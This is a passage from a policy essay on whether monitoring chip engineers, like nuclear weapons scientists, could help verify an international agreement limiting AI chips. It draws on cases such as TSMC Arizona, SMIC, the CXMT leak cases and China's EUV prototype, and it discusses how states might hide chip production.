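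That is a fair answer as far as the state is concerned, but monitoring specialists also intrudes on their private lives. If skills take two generations to disappear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested, a specialist might stay on the list until death. An agreement would at least need a rule for removing people, perhaps after a fixed number of years away from related work. Resolution 1441 is also a poor precedent for a voluntary agreement, because the Security Council imposed it on a state that it had already found in "material breach" of its obligations. A government with a clean record would have much better grounds for refusing.

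The checks would fall mostly on innocent people. In the illustration with 5 percent diverted, about 57 of every 60 visits would be to someone who had done nothing wrong. A short visit at work once a year is a small burden, and the specialists might accept it. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, but they were not commenting on foreign inspectors coming to their own laboratories. In a police state, a specialist could not freely accept or refuse an interview, and even an innocent one might be punished for a careless answer.

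The most serious objection is that someone could use the list to kill the people on it. As far as anyone knows, Israel killed Iran's scientists without help from inspectors' records, but a list that included current workplaces would be very useful to an attacker. Even an honest government might falsify the list to protect its people.

Inspectors could reduce the danger by holding less information. The state might keep the register and give inspectors only numbered, sealed entries that it could not alter later. Inspectors would pick numbers at random and open only those entries, so a leak would expose a few dozen people rather than the whole cadre. But they could no longer compare the full list with their own records, which was how they knew Iraq's list was incomplete, so a government could leave people off with much less risk of discovery.

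## How much of advanced chipmaking depends on engineers' experience?

Chip engineers, like weapons scientists, keep what they know after their factory closes. Negotiators of an agreement to limit AI chips would therefore have to ask how far a government could get with money and machines alone, and how much sooner it would succeed with experienced people. We have more evidence on this for chips than for bombs, because companies often move production between sites, engineers often change employers, and companies measure the results.

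### How a fab works

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines build up the circuits in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material. The patterns sit on plates called masks, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts about 81 masks for a modern 5-nanometer design. (Chipmakers label each generation of their processes in nanometers, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) write that chipmaking already involved hundreds of separate operations in the 1990s, and that many of the steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science".

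In chipmaking, yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The cost of each working chip is the cost of processing the wafer divided by the number of chips on it that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be defective, and that the failure rate can later fall below 10 percent. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of a working chip to one ninth.

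High yields are difficult because small errors add up. In an invented example, suppose a process has 500 steps and each one leaves a chip undamaged 99 percent of the time. Fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive. If each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, 61 percent would survive, and at 99.99 percent, 95 percent would. Real steps also affect one another, so engineers cannot perfect each one separately and then combine them.

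Process know-how is engineers' knowledge of how to tune all these steps to work together. Even older fabs adjust their machines for individual wafers or batches, according to SemiAnalysis. A fab may also try a mask on several machines of the same type, then use it only on the one that gives the best yield. Machine learning now helps engineers allow for differences between machines, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology* reports that this is becoming harder as circuits shrink.

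A fab with a low yield can still produce chips, but they cost more and each machine turns out fewer good ones. If a government that wanted AI chips had enough machines, it could accept a yield of 30 percent and match the output of a company with a yield of 90 percent by processing three times as many wafers. Experienced engineers would mostly save such a government money and equipment. It would need them to make chips at all only if the yield without them were close to zero.

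### Intel copies what it cannot explain

In the 1980s Intel had half a dozen large chip plants that nominally used the same technology, but each plant's manager chose its machines and settings. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later chaired the company, recalls that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". For one generation of chips, a new plant took about a year to match the original plant's yield.

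Intel responded by copying everything that might affect the process, whether or not anyone could show that it mattered. A new fab got the same machines, software and settings as the old one, and pipes with the same diameter and number of bends. According to Barrett, even the paint and tiles matched. Engineers had learned not to trust their own judgment about what was irrelevant. Air pressure had turned out to affect the newer processes, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had ruined the results.

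Intel used this method, called Copy Exactly, to move its next generation of chips to two new fabs, which matched the original fab's yields from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, within a week engineers traced it to a mistyped setting, because so little else differed between the sites.

Intel's use of Copy Exactly is good evidence that engineers at a leading company did not fully know why their own process worked. The Fogbank workers in Tennessee likewise did not know that their process needed an impurity. But Copy Exactly is weaker evidence that a new fab needs veterans, because Intel found a way to move a process that nobody fully understood. The method works only if the copier can inspect the original and buy the same machines. A country without that access would depend more on engineers who can work out which differences matter.

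Barrett also describes how Intel caught up with Japanese chipmakers, which made chips more cheaply and reliably in the mid-1980s. Intel flew large groups of staff to Japan to tour factories. After about two years, they concluded that the Japanese were just applying statistics and good engineering discipline, and that none of it was very sophisticated or secret. Intel trained its whole company in these methods, and by about 1990 Japanese executives were coming to see how Intel did it. A capable company could therefore close a large gap in roughly five years by looking at its rivals' factories and retraining its staff.

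### Why companies send people as well as documents

Appleyard and colleagues studied two chipmakers in detail under pseudonyms. Although the more successful one, "Multiplex Electronics", insisted on identical machines at every site, much as Intel did, it still brought staff from the receiving fab to the development site for six months to a year. A team of 20 to 30 people then managed the move, using a large binder of specifications and likely kinds of failure. Both sites partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched, and the company expected the new site's yield to come within 1 percent of the old one's.

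The other company, "Supreme Technologies", sent fewer people for shorter visits, and its project ran about a year late. But the short visits probably did not cause the delay, because it arose while the company was still developing the process, in which about 90 percent of the steps were new.

Appleyard and colleagues found that nearly all the companies they studied exchanged staff in this way. They explain that the documents usually describe the recipe that worked, while details of failed experiments are often found only in one engineer's notebook or memory. Only some of this knowledge is tacit, because anything in a notebook is already written down. A company that kept better records, or a government that ordered its engineers to write everything down, could send fewer people.

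They also doubted that a company could acquire a rival's process by hiring its best engineers. They wrote that hiring them "may be necessary, but it is not sufficient", because the skill seems to belong to the organization as well as to individuals. Sims later used the idea of transactional knowledge to make the same point about weapons laboratories.

### What learning curves measure

Economists have tried to measure how much chipmakers learn from practice. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They estimated that the cost of making a chip fell by about 20 percent each time a company doubled the total number it had made. If Q is that total, the cost of the next chip is

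C(Q) = C(1) × Q^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is therefore about 0.32

After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in total output, the cost would be about 11 percent of its starting level.

A company's costs fell three times as much when it made an extra chip itself as when another company made one. Experience therefore mostly benefited the company that gained it, but it also helped other companies, those abroad as much as those at home. Irwin and Klenow also found that practice with one generation of memory chips did little to lower the cost of the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. This is a problem for the idea of a lasting cadre, because engineers who stopped work for ten years would return to machines and processes several generations newer than the ones they had practiced on. But the data cover companies' output, not their engineers'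 careers, and an engineer may carry general judgment to the next generation even if the fab's yield starts low again.

In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), Hatch and Mowery found that yields improved because engineers deliberately investigated defects, not simply because fabs had made more chips. Some of what the engineers learned applied only to the site where they had developed the process, and the company lost it when production moved. These moves went better when the two sites were close together and had the same equipment. In Appleyard and colleagues' data, fabs that started with many defects had great difficulty catching up with those that started with few, especially with the most advanced processes.

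More recent estimates are similar on the whole. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data on contract chipmakers from 2004 to 2019 and estimated a learning rate of about 22 percent, with large spillovers between countries. They could not identify what caused the spillovers, but they list hiring foreign engineers among the likely causes, along with joint research, foreign investment, and customers who order from fabs in several countries. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports smaller learning effects in memory chips after allowing for companies that make several products at once, and finds that companies learn most early in a product's life.

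None of these estimates measures tacit skill, because costs fall as engineers gain judgment but also as they correct the written recipe and adjust the machines. A fab that lost all its engineers but kept its recipes and machines might maintain much of its yield for a while, but no one has tested this.

### Arizona and Hokkaido

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States. It had to move a working process about 11,000 kilometers from almost everyone who knew how to run it. According to SemiAnalysis, 87 percent of its more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan.

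Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install the equipment at its first Arizona fab, and that it postponed full production there from 2024 to 2025. TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments, which were nearing their end in May 2026 (TrendForce, *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout*). It also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in its Taiwanese fabs, many for a year or more.

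Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said that by October 2024 the Arizona fab's early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan (TrendForce, *TSMC's First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields*, 2024). He had an obvious interest in good news and gave only the difference, not the yields themselves. Still, a company struggling to transfer its know-how would be unlikely to report a higher yield at the new site than at home. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the fab is now increasing production and contributing to profits.

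TSMC's Arizona project shows that a determined owner can move an advanced process in about four years. But TSMC moved documents, machines, managers and a thousand experienced engineers together, so we cannot tell how much of the yield depended on the engineers. The delay was mainly in construction and installation, so it is weak evidence about process know-how. The process was also not TSMC's newest. *Star Hostage*, an early 2025 article in China Brief, puts the Arizona fabs two or three years behind the best ones in Taiwan, so engineers in Taiwan had already solved most of the problems.

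TSMC may also have sent more Taiwanese staff than it needed. A group of current and former employees has sued the company in the United States, alleging bias against Americans. If the allegation is true, bias would be another reason for TSMC's choice of staff. The company still sees staffing abroad as a weakness. In September 2026 its co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, described a gap in managing talent overseas (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

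Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, had a harder task because it had no advanced process of its own. It partnered with IBM, which had demonstrated a 2-nanometer chip in its laboratory, and sent about 150 engineers to work at IBM's research site in Albany, New York. Rapidus started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and announced working 2-nanometer transistors that July. This was fast, but making a working transistor is much easier than making complete chips with a good yield. The company planned to begin mass production in 2027.

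IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015, so its researchers could teach Rapidus's visiting engineers how to make the new transistor but had never mass-produced it. If Rapidus reaches a high yield on schedule, its engineers will have learned the last and most expensive part of the job without a teacher who had done it before. That would be better evidence than Arizona that a well-funded company can manage without such teachers, although Rapidus also hired many veterans of older Japanese chipmakers and could buy the best foreign machines.

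### Liang Mong-song and the early Chinese fabs

The companies that opened these fabs wanted to transfer their know-how to the new sites. A country trying to get around a limit on chips would more often have to recruit engineers against their former employers' wishes, and several lawsuits show how such recruitment has worked.

The engineer Zhang Rujing left Taiwan in 2000 and founded SMIC, now China's largest chipmaker. TSMC sued SMIC over patents and trade secrets in 2003, 2006 and 2009, and China Brief describes the suits as successful. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. Even with experienced people and, according to the jury, TSMC's confidential information, SMIC did not reach the front of the industry. Khan (2021) wrote in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that China could make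 only small amounts of 14-nanometer chips, a process six years behind the best available. TSMC had kept improving, so the knowledge that left in 2000 was soon out of date.

Liang Mong-song is the best-known example of an engineer who seems to have made a difference to two competitors. He was a senior research manager at TSMC until 2009 and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets. By then Samsung had begun producing 14-nanometer chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. But Samsung was already a leading chipmaker and had developed earlier processes with IBM, so it might have succeeded without him.

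SMIC was much further behind when Liang became its co-chief executive in October 2017. It had been making 28-nanometer chips for about two years, and it began producing 14-nanometer ones two years after he arrived. Liang said in a December 2020 resignation letter that he had led more than 2,000 engineers from 28 to 7 nanometers in about three years, work that usually took a decade or more, though he ended up staying at the company. In 2023 analysts who took apart a new Huawei phone found a 7-nanometer chip that SMIC had made.

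The timing is the strongest public evidence that one experienced leader can speed up a chipmaker. But a company is most likely to recruit somebody like Liang when it is about to spend heavily on a new process, and SMIC was also buying foreign machines. Liang was also writing about his own achievements during a dispute with the board. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of his judgment from that of any details he remembered about TSMC's processes, or from the work of the 2,000 engineers, most of whom were presumably SMIC's own.

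### Samsung's memory process and the hiring of TSMC staff

South Korean cases show more clearly what people took with them. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking 18-nanometer DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory company. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people over a newer Samsung process. They alleged that one former researcher had copied details of several hundred steps by hand onto 12 pages, and that former Samsung employees at CXMT had used the information to develop CXMT's own version, which went into production in 2023.

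If the allegation is true, the 12 pages were probably useful because CXMT had people who could interpret them. A dozen pages can list the order of several hundred steps and the main settings, but they have little room to explain what to do when a machine behaves differently. The veterans therefore seem to have combined the documents with their own experience to adapt the recipe to a different fab.

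Court records also make documents look more important than they are. Prosecutors can show a judge a stolen file or a page of handwriting. They have a much weaker case against an engineer who took nothing but remembers how to recognize a bad wafer, so fewer such cases reach court, even if engineers pass on knowledge from memory more often.

The evidence on former TSMC staff at Huawei has the opposite weakness, because it shows where people went but not what they brought. The China Brief article used profiles on MaiMai, a Chinese site similar to LinkedIn, to identify dozens of former TSMC specialists working at Huawei in jobs that included etching, lithography and improving yields. Many had apparently worked at TSMC's fabs in China rather than in Taiwan. The article acknowledges that such moves are common between technology companies and offers no evidence that any of these people took secrets.

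Taiwan's government treats the recruitment of its engineers as a security threat. Simov and Swanström (2025), in *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply*, report that Taiwanese investigators have recorded more than 100 suspected attempts since 2020. In March 2025, 180 agents raided 11 companies, including SMIC, which investigators accuse of recruiting through a shell company that claimed to be from Samoa. Chinese companies also hire senior managers and let them bring former colleagues. This suggests that recruiters know how much of the skill is held by teams, and it avoids the problem that Appleyard and colleagues saw in hiring individuals. Simov and Swanström add that many Taiwanese engineers hesitate to move because Chinese employers may doubt their loyalty and people at home may call them traitors.

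### The Chinese lithography prototype

Lithography is the step that projects the pattern onto the wafer, and for the most advanced chips it requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. China therefore cannot buy a machine that would let its chipmakers use ASML's skill without learning it.

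Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's technology, according to two people with knowledge of the project. Many were Chinese-born specialists who had recently retired. China had begun an aggressive recruitment drive in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project gave recruits identity cards with false names to use at work.

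The same people said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge. This is the most direct claim in any of these cases that experience was decisive. It comes from anonymous insiders, and Reuters could confirm only parts of it elsewhere. One recruit it named was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. (ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a different former engineer, whom it had accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters could not establish whether it had taken legal action against anyone in the lithography program.)

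The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries. It used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk, and those who succeeded received a bonus. The project was apparently trying to turn this assembly skill into a record that others could follow.

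The biggest remaining obstacle was the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team struggled to find an equivalent. ASML's veterans knew what the mirrors had to do but had presumably never made one. The British scientists who came home from Los Alamos were in a similar position. A country that recruited only ASML's engineers would get only part of the skill needed to build ASML's machine.

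The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team would be much faster on either schedule, but it already knew that the technology worked and had ASML's parts to study, which would shorten the project even without veteran engineers.

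In 2026 most of the public progress was in simpler machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times in July, reported that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology. Chipmakers can use it for fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. Aishengna had absorbed teams from two other Chinese lithography companies and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines needed more testing, and JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a few is very different from running them reliably for thousands of wafers.

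In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components came from China. The light source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's commercial sources produce at least 250 watts. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suggested that such announcements help attract funding and support arguments against export restrictions. These experts were outsiders commenting on one start-up's light source, so they may have known little about the Shenzhen machine. The insiders who expected chips by 2030 knew more about it but may have been too optimistic about their own project.

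### What else could explain China's progress?

China's chipmakers had much help besides experienced recruits. Their fabs relied on foreign machines, which Khan listed in 2021 among the inputs that China could get only from the United States and its allies. China still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. A modern machine contains much of its maker's skill, and Goldberg and colleagues think that suppliers also spread knowledge from one fab to another. Some of SMIC's progress may therefore come from the expertise of ASML and other toolmakers.

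Money is another explanation. Khan put China's subsidies at $15 billion a year, but Goldberg and colleagues estimate that its support has not been unusually large for the size of its market. They also note that China had more trouble reaching the front of the industry than other Asian economies that used similar policies. They attribute the difference to those economies' better access to foreign technology as American allies, and they found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without a lot of foreign technology. This is good evidence that money alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about tacit skill, because "foreign technology" includes machines and licenses as well as people.

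China also trained its own engineers. Foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of its chipmaking capacity in 2021, so many Chinese engineers could learn in a well-run fab without leaving the country. SMIC has been operating for more than two decades, and its staff had years of practice with older processes by the time Liang arrived. We can't tell how much of SMIC's progress to credit to him without estimating how much its staff would have achieved under someone else.

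Comparing different kinds of equipment roughly holds money and national policy constant. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese companies now sell a great deal of equipment for etching and for depositing layers, but make only about five lithography machines a year to ASML's 130. Gerald Yin had worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials before he founded AMEC, one of the leading Chinese etching companies, in 2004. The drive to recruit ASML's engineers began 15 years later. The pattern fits the idea that veterans matter, but it also fits the simpler explanation that lithography is harder. In addition, early subsidies went mostly to fabs, with only 8 percent for equipment and materials.

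| Case | Documents | Equipment | Experienced people | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | Full access | Same types of machine | More than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan | Most problems already solved in Taiwan |
| Rapidus and IBM | IBM's research process | Bought new | About 150 engineers trained in Albany | Government money and Japanese veterans |
| Liang at SMIC | None proved | Imported by SMIC | Liang and possibly some colleagues | Heavy investment and SMIC's own staff |
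| Samsung and CXMT | Proved in one case, alleged in another | Bought by CXMT | Former Samsung employees | CXMT's own development work |
| Former TSMC staff at Huawei | None shown | None shown | Dozens, from online profiles | Ordinary changes of job |
| EUV prototype | Unclear | Salvaged and secondhand parts | Former ASML engineers | State funding and knowing that EUV works |

In every case with a clear result, people arrived together with documents, machines or both, so none of the cases shows how much tacit skill contributed on its own. None involves a company that had the right machines and a complete recipe but nobody who had used them. SMIC under Liang comes closest to the reverse, because an expert joined a fab that was already running, and it made several years' progress in about three. If Liang's account is roughly right, experienced leadership can save a chipmaker years, but only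 if the company already has thousands of trained engineers and can buy the machines.

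## Are chip engineers a stronger case for verification than weapons scientists?

An agreement to limit AI chips would work only if governments knew roughly how many chips existed. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each known fab and track them to registered data centers, but a secret fab could supply uncounted chips to a secret data center. The secret fab would need engineers who knew how to run it, and most such engineers already work for a few large companies. Inspectors might therefore find the fab by noticing that some of these engineers had left their jobs.

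### Ways to get undeclared chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes three ways to make AI chips in secret. A government could under-report what a declared fab produces, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a fab that inspectors don't know about. The proposed remedies mostly concern hardware and include instruments on the machines, searches for hidden rooms, checks on what fabs buy and toolmakers sell, and satellites to spot construction.

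A government could also hide chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They also think nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

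A secret fab is therefore not the most urgent danger, but it would matter more the longer an agreement lasted, because hidden chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Better algorithms could also let a government do something dangerous with fewer or weaker chips, which a smaller and simpler fab could make.

By a rough calculation, a secret fab could be quite small. About 60 of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, fit on a wafer. If a fab made chips of this size and 30 percent of them worked, it would need about 560 wafers to make 10,000 working chips, enough for a data center near the lower limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. That is about 17 days' output for a line that processes 1,000 wafers a month, while a large commercial fab processes tens of thousands. The government would also need high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory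 that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and nearly all of it comes from three companies.

### People in the verification proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Five include protections for whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence, but only two include monitoring where researchers work. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, is the first-listed author of both of those proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten class this monitoring as a way to find hidden data centers, not secret chip factories.

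One of the two is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and restricts some research. Inspectors could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work on related ones, monitor their employment, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

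It is unclear whether the monitoring would cover chip engineers. The restricted topics include advances in making AI chips, so it seems to apply to engineers who develop new manufacturing processes. But the notes to the draft describe monitoring chip engineers as optional, for states willing to pay for it. They suggest monitoring the companies might be cheaper, since chipmaking depends on so many firms that a small rogue group would struggle to make chips alone.

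The draft also shares some weaknesses with the inspections in Iraq. The interviewee's own government may oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and an engineer with an official in the room would have the same reason to keep quiet as Saddam's scientists had. Even a frank interview might not lead to an inspection, because the United States and China would both have to approve a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either could block a visit to its own secret fab, though a refusal would look suspicious.

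The ISTC, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for monitoring employment, is a weak one because it mainly paid scientists rather than keeping track of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence that a state is complying. Three use technology in or near the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The layers that involve people rely on the fact that it is hard to get a large group to keep a secret. Employees would meet inspectors regularly, so a meeting would not identify anyone as an informer. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told the researchers that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it has to pass several approvals and tests.

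Baker and colleagues accept that a government could limit a secret project to a few people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. They also expect that AI could reduce the number of people such a project needs.

Chip workers have a smaller role in other proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have fab inspectors interview employees. They think that a covert chip supply chain would be very hard to build and that whistleblower programs might be enough to expose one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes interviews in its inspections of AI developers, but only production checks in its inspections of fabs. The chip manufacturing measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cover buildings, equipment, materials and chips.

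These proposals would involve people because people know what is going on and may reveal it. The argument from tacit knowledge is instead that inspectors should follow engineers because a fab cannot work without them. The two arguments lead to different lists of people. An electrician who wired a secret fab could expose it as well as any engineer could, but would not be on a list of people with rare skills.

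Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are the most skeptical about tracking people. A government can show inspectors what a known team is doing, but proving that no other team exists is very hard. They consider it extremely difficult to count everyone who might have relevant knowledge, and comparatively easy to count all cutting-edge AI hardware. They add that a system for continuously watching key staff would be a very attractive target for spies.

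Yet one of their footnotes contains what may be the best argument for counting chip engineers. The more people and money a country puts into its known chip production, the less it has left for secret production. If inspectors could account for nearly all of a country's experienced engineers, they could estimate the maximum size of any hidden fab.

### Comparing the two groups

| | Nuclear weapons specialists | Chip engineers |
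|---|---|---|
| Number | From about 50 leading American designers to about 60,000 Russians with useful knowledge | Hundreds of thousands of staff, of whom a few thousand may be crucial |
| Lawful civilian work | Most of them in a disarmed country, but outside their old specialty | Nearly all of them, in their own specialty |
| How fast skills go out of date | Slowly, since an old design still works | Within a few years at the leading companies |
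| Scarce equipment | Enrichment plants or reactors, which several countries have built | EUV machines, which only one company sells |
| Hiring abroad | Rare, and usually secret | Common, and often legal |
| Staff for a secret site | Hundreds or thousands if it makes its own fissile material | Probably hundreds for a small fab |

The number of chip engineers is uncertain. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 staff at ten leading hardware companies, but this includes 263,000 people at Samsung and 208,000 at Huawei, many of whom make phones and other products. Another 62,000 work at Nvidia and AMD, which design chips but do not own fabs. The other six companies employ 363,000 people: Intel (125,000), TSMC (84,000), SK Hynix (47,000), ASML (44,000), Micron (43,000) and SMIC (20,000). This smaller total still includes accountants and sales staff, and it excludes Samsung's chip division and many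 suppliers.

Scher and colleagues suggest that only a few thousand researchers may be crucial, but they do not explain how they reached that number. As with the Soviet weapons scientists, the number depends on whether it includes only leaders or also the engineers who make designs work. Chipmaking probably relies on these engineers even more than weapons programs did, because producing a high yield of working chips takes many small adjustments.

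When the US government agreed in 2024 to subsidize three large TSMC fabs in Arizona, it expected them to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or 2,000 per fab, and more than 20,000 construction jobs. A small secret fab would need fewer operators, but it would still need specialists in each of the same kinds of steps. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to learn a single process from IBM, so 200 experienced people is a reasonable guess for a small fab.

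### Why following engineers might work

Bomb designers might have to stay on a list for life, but chip engineers' skills go out of date much faster, so inspectors could remove anyone who had been out of the industry for perhaps five years. This would keep the list current and be fairer to the people on it. However, MIRI's draft would stop research into better manufacturing processes. If that worked, no newer process would replace the most advanced one, so engineers' experience would remain valuable for longer.

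The main argument in favor is that a secret fab would have to recruit from an industry that inspectors can see. Suppose a hypothetical country has 20,000 chip engineers, 5 percent of whom leave their employers in a normal year. If the government moved 200 to a secret fab, departures would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, which could be mistaken for normal variation. It would be more suspicious if specialists in lithography, etching and yield all left within a few months and none joined another known fab.

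Chip companies would often help with verification, since they already worry that departing staff will take secrets with them. Many engineers also post their jobs online, which is how researchers found former TSMC staff at Huawei. Weapons laboratories are far less open. But a chip company's personnel records could also be false if the government had ordered it to supply the staff.

The number of random checks inspectors need depends mostly on the share of people who have been diverted, rather than the length of the list. With 200 diverted out of 20,000, about 300 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, if the list were complete and nobody had a convincing cover job. If inspectors had to sample from all 363,000 people at the six companies, they would need about 5,400 checks for the same chance of finding one of those 200. They would do better to choose one country and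 concentrate on the rarest skills.

A secret fab would also have to stay secret for longer than a bomb design project, because designers can finish their work but a fab has to keep running for as long as the government wants chips. During that time it has to buy chemicals and spare parts and replace staff who leave, and each new recruit is another person who might reveal it.

### Why machines may matter more

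For the most advanced chips, inspectors may have an easier target in the EUV machines used to make them. ASML has sold only a few hundred, and each weighs well over 100 tons and needs regular maintenance. Tagging every machine and checking that it was still in place would be far easier than keeping track of a few hundred thousand people. If no machine were missing, a secret team of excellent process engineers would not have the equipment to make these chips.

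This argument would fail if a country learned to build its own EUV machines, as China is trying to do. The most important people to follow would then be the engineers who design and maintain lithography machines and the specialists who make the mirrors. They are far fewer than fab engineers, and they work on what is probably the slowest part of the job. Centrifuge engineers mattered more than bomb designers in Iraq for the same reason.

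A government might also settle for older machines. SMIC made 7-nanometer chips with deep ultraviolet machines, which are much more common than EUV machines and harder to account for. But making advanced chips with older machines takes more skill, because engineers have to line up repeated exposures of the same layer almost perfectly. A list of engineers would be most useful in this case, because inspectors might have trouble finding the machines, but few people would know how to get a good yield from them.

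The list would be much less useful for still older processes. MIRI's draft counts any chip made at 28 nanometers or below as advanced. Companies began mass-producing 28-nanometer chips around 2011, and engineers in many countries now know how to make them. These chips would need far more electricity than newer chips for the same work, but a government might accept that if algorithms improved enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. They expect hidden data centers to become undetectable before then, in which case inspectors would already have a worse problem.

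A register of the best specialists and their employers would also be very useful to the Chinese companies that recruit Taiwanese engineers. Chipmakers would therefore have good reason to oppose it, even if they had nothing to hide from inspectors. After the killings in Iran, some engineers might also worry about their safety.

### Cheating at a licensed fab

Disarmament ends weapons work, but an agreement on AI chips would probably let licensed fabs stay open, since the world needs chips for many other things. MIRI's draft agreement even allows AI chip production to continue where inspectors can track it. The fabs would keep their engineers in practice and train new ones every year, so inspectors would have to keep looking indefinitely for people who had moved to secret work.

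Checks on where engineers work might also miss the easiest way to cheat, which is to do it at a licensed fab. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers of AI chips a month, with 60 chips on each, and reports a yield of 70 percent when the true yield is 80 percent. It would have six undeclared working chips from every wafer, or 120,000 a month. The checks would find nothing wrong, because none of its engineers would have changed jobs.

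Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejected chips and watching the fab destroy them. A rule in MIRI's draft could help, since it treats defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Interviewing the engineers who track yield would also help, because they would know the true figure.

Inspectors would also need to judge whether a reported yield was plausible for that process and fab at that stage of the process's development. This takes recent experience, so an inspection agency would have to hire its own chip engineers. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a better reason to recruit chip engineers than to monitor them.

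### Laws that already control chip workers

Several governments already restrict what chip engineers may do, mainly to stop rivals from catching up. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limits how "US persons" may support advanced chipmaking in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. US persons need a license to supply or service equipment, materials or technology for a Chinese fab that makes certain advanced chips, even if none of it comes from the United States. For processors, the rule covers fabs working at 16 or 14 nanometers and below.

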